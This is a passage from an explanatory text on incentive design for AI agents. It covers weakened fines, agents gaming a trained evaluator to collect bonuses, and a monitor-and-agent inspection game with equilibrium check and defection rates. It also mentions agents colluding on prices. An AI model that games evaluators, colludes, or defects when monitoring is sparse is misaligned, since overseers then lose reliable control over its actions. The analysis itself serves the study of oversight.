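The agents may not have been free-riding strategically. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be a sensible way to follow instructions. If the agents were doing that, naming a lead worked because it gave one agent a different instruction. The same instruction might do little for an agent whose owner benefits from the unsafe product.

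### Utilities and enforcement

All these schemes depend on what the agents value, which may differ from the utilities the designer wrote down. Suppose a designer sets a fine of 3 on defection, but an agent's training leads it to count money at half its value. The fine then has an effect of only 1.5, so the agent still defects against cooperators. An agent may also ignore incentives altogether. Most of the models in Huynh and colleagues' experiments paid almost the same amount at every positive level of risk, so a moderate fine might not have changed their behaviour either. In such cases, a fine works only if it leads an owner to rewrite the instructions or a developer to retrain the model.

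Measured rewards create another problem: agents can optimize the measurement instead of the goal. MAC-SPGG uses a trained evaluator to score summaries, and a model that learns to raise its score can collect the bonus without helping the group. The designer should therefore measure deviation gains again after introducing a scheme, and count attempts to exploit the evaluator as deviations.

The person or program that enforces the rules also has incentives. Suppose an agent gains 2 by defecting but is fined 8 if a monitor checks. Each check lowers the monitor's payoff by 1, and catching a defection raises it by 5. The monitor has no reason to check an agent that never defects, but an agent that is never checked will defect. In the only equilibrium, the monitor checks a quarter of the time and the agent defects a fifth of the time.

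Doubling the fine does not reduce defection in this game, because the monitor would check half as often and the agent would still defect a fifth of the time. The monitor can do better by committing to check more than a quarter of the time, whatever it expects to find, because the agent would then never defect. But the monitor must keep running checks that find nothing, and its owner will be tempted to cut them.

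The enforcer may not want the rule to work. For example, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when its sellers' agents keep prices high, so it would be a poor choice to enforce a ban on collusion.
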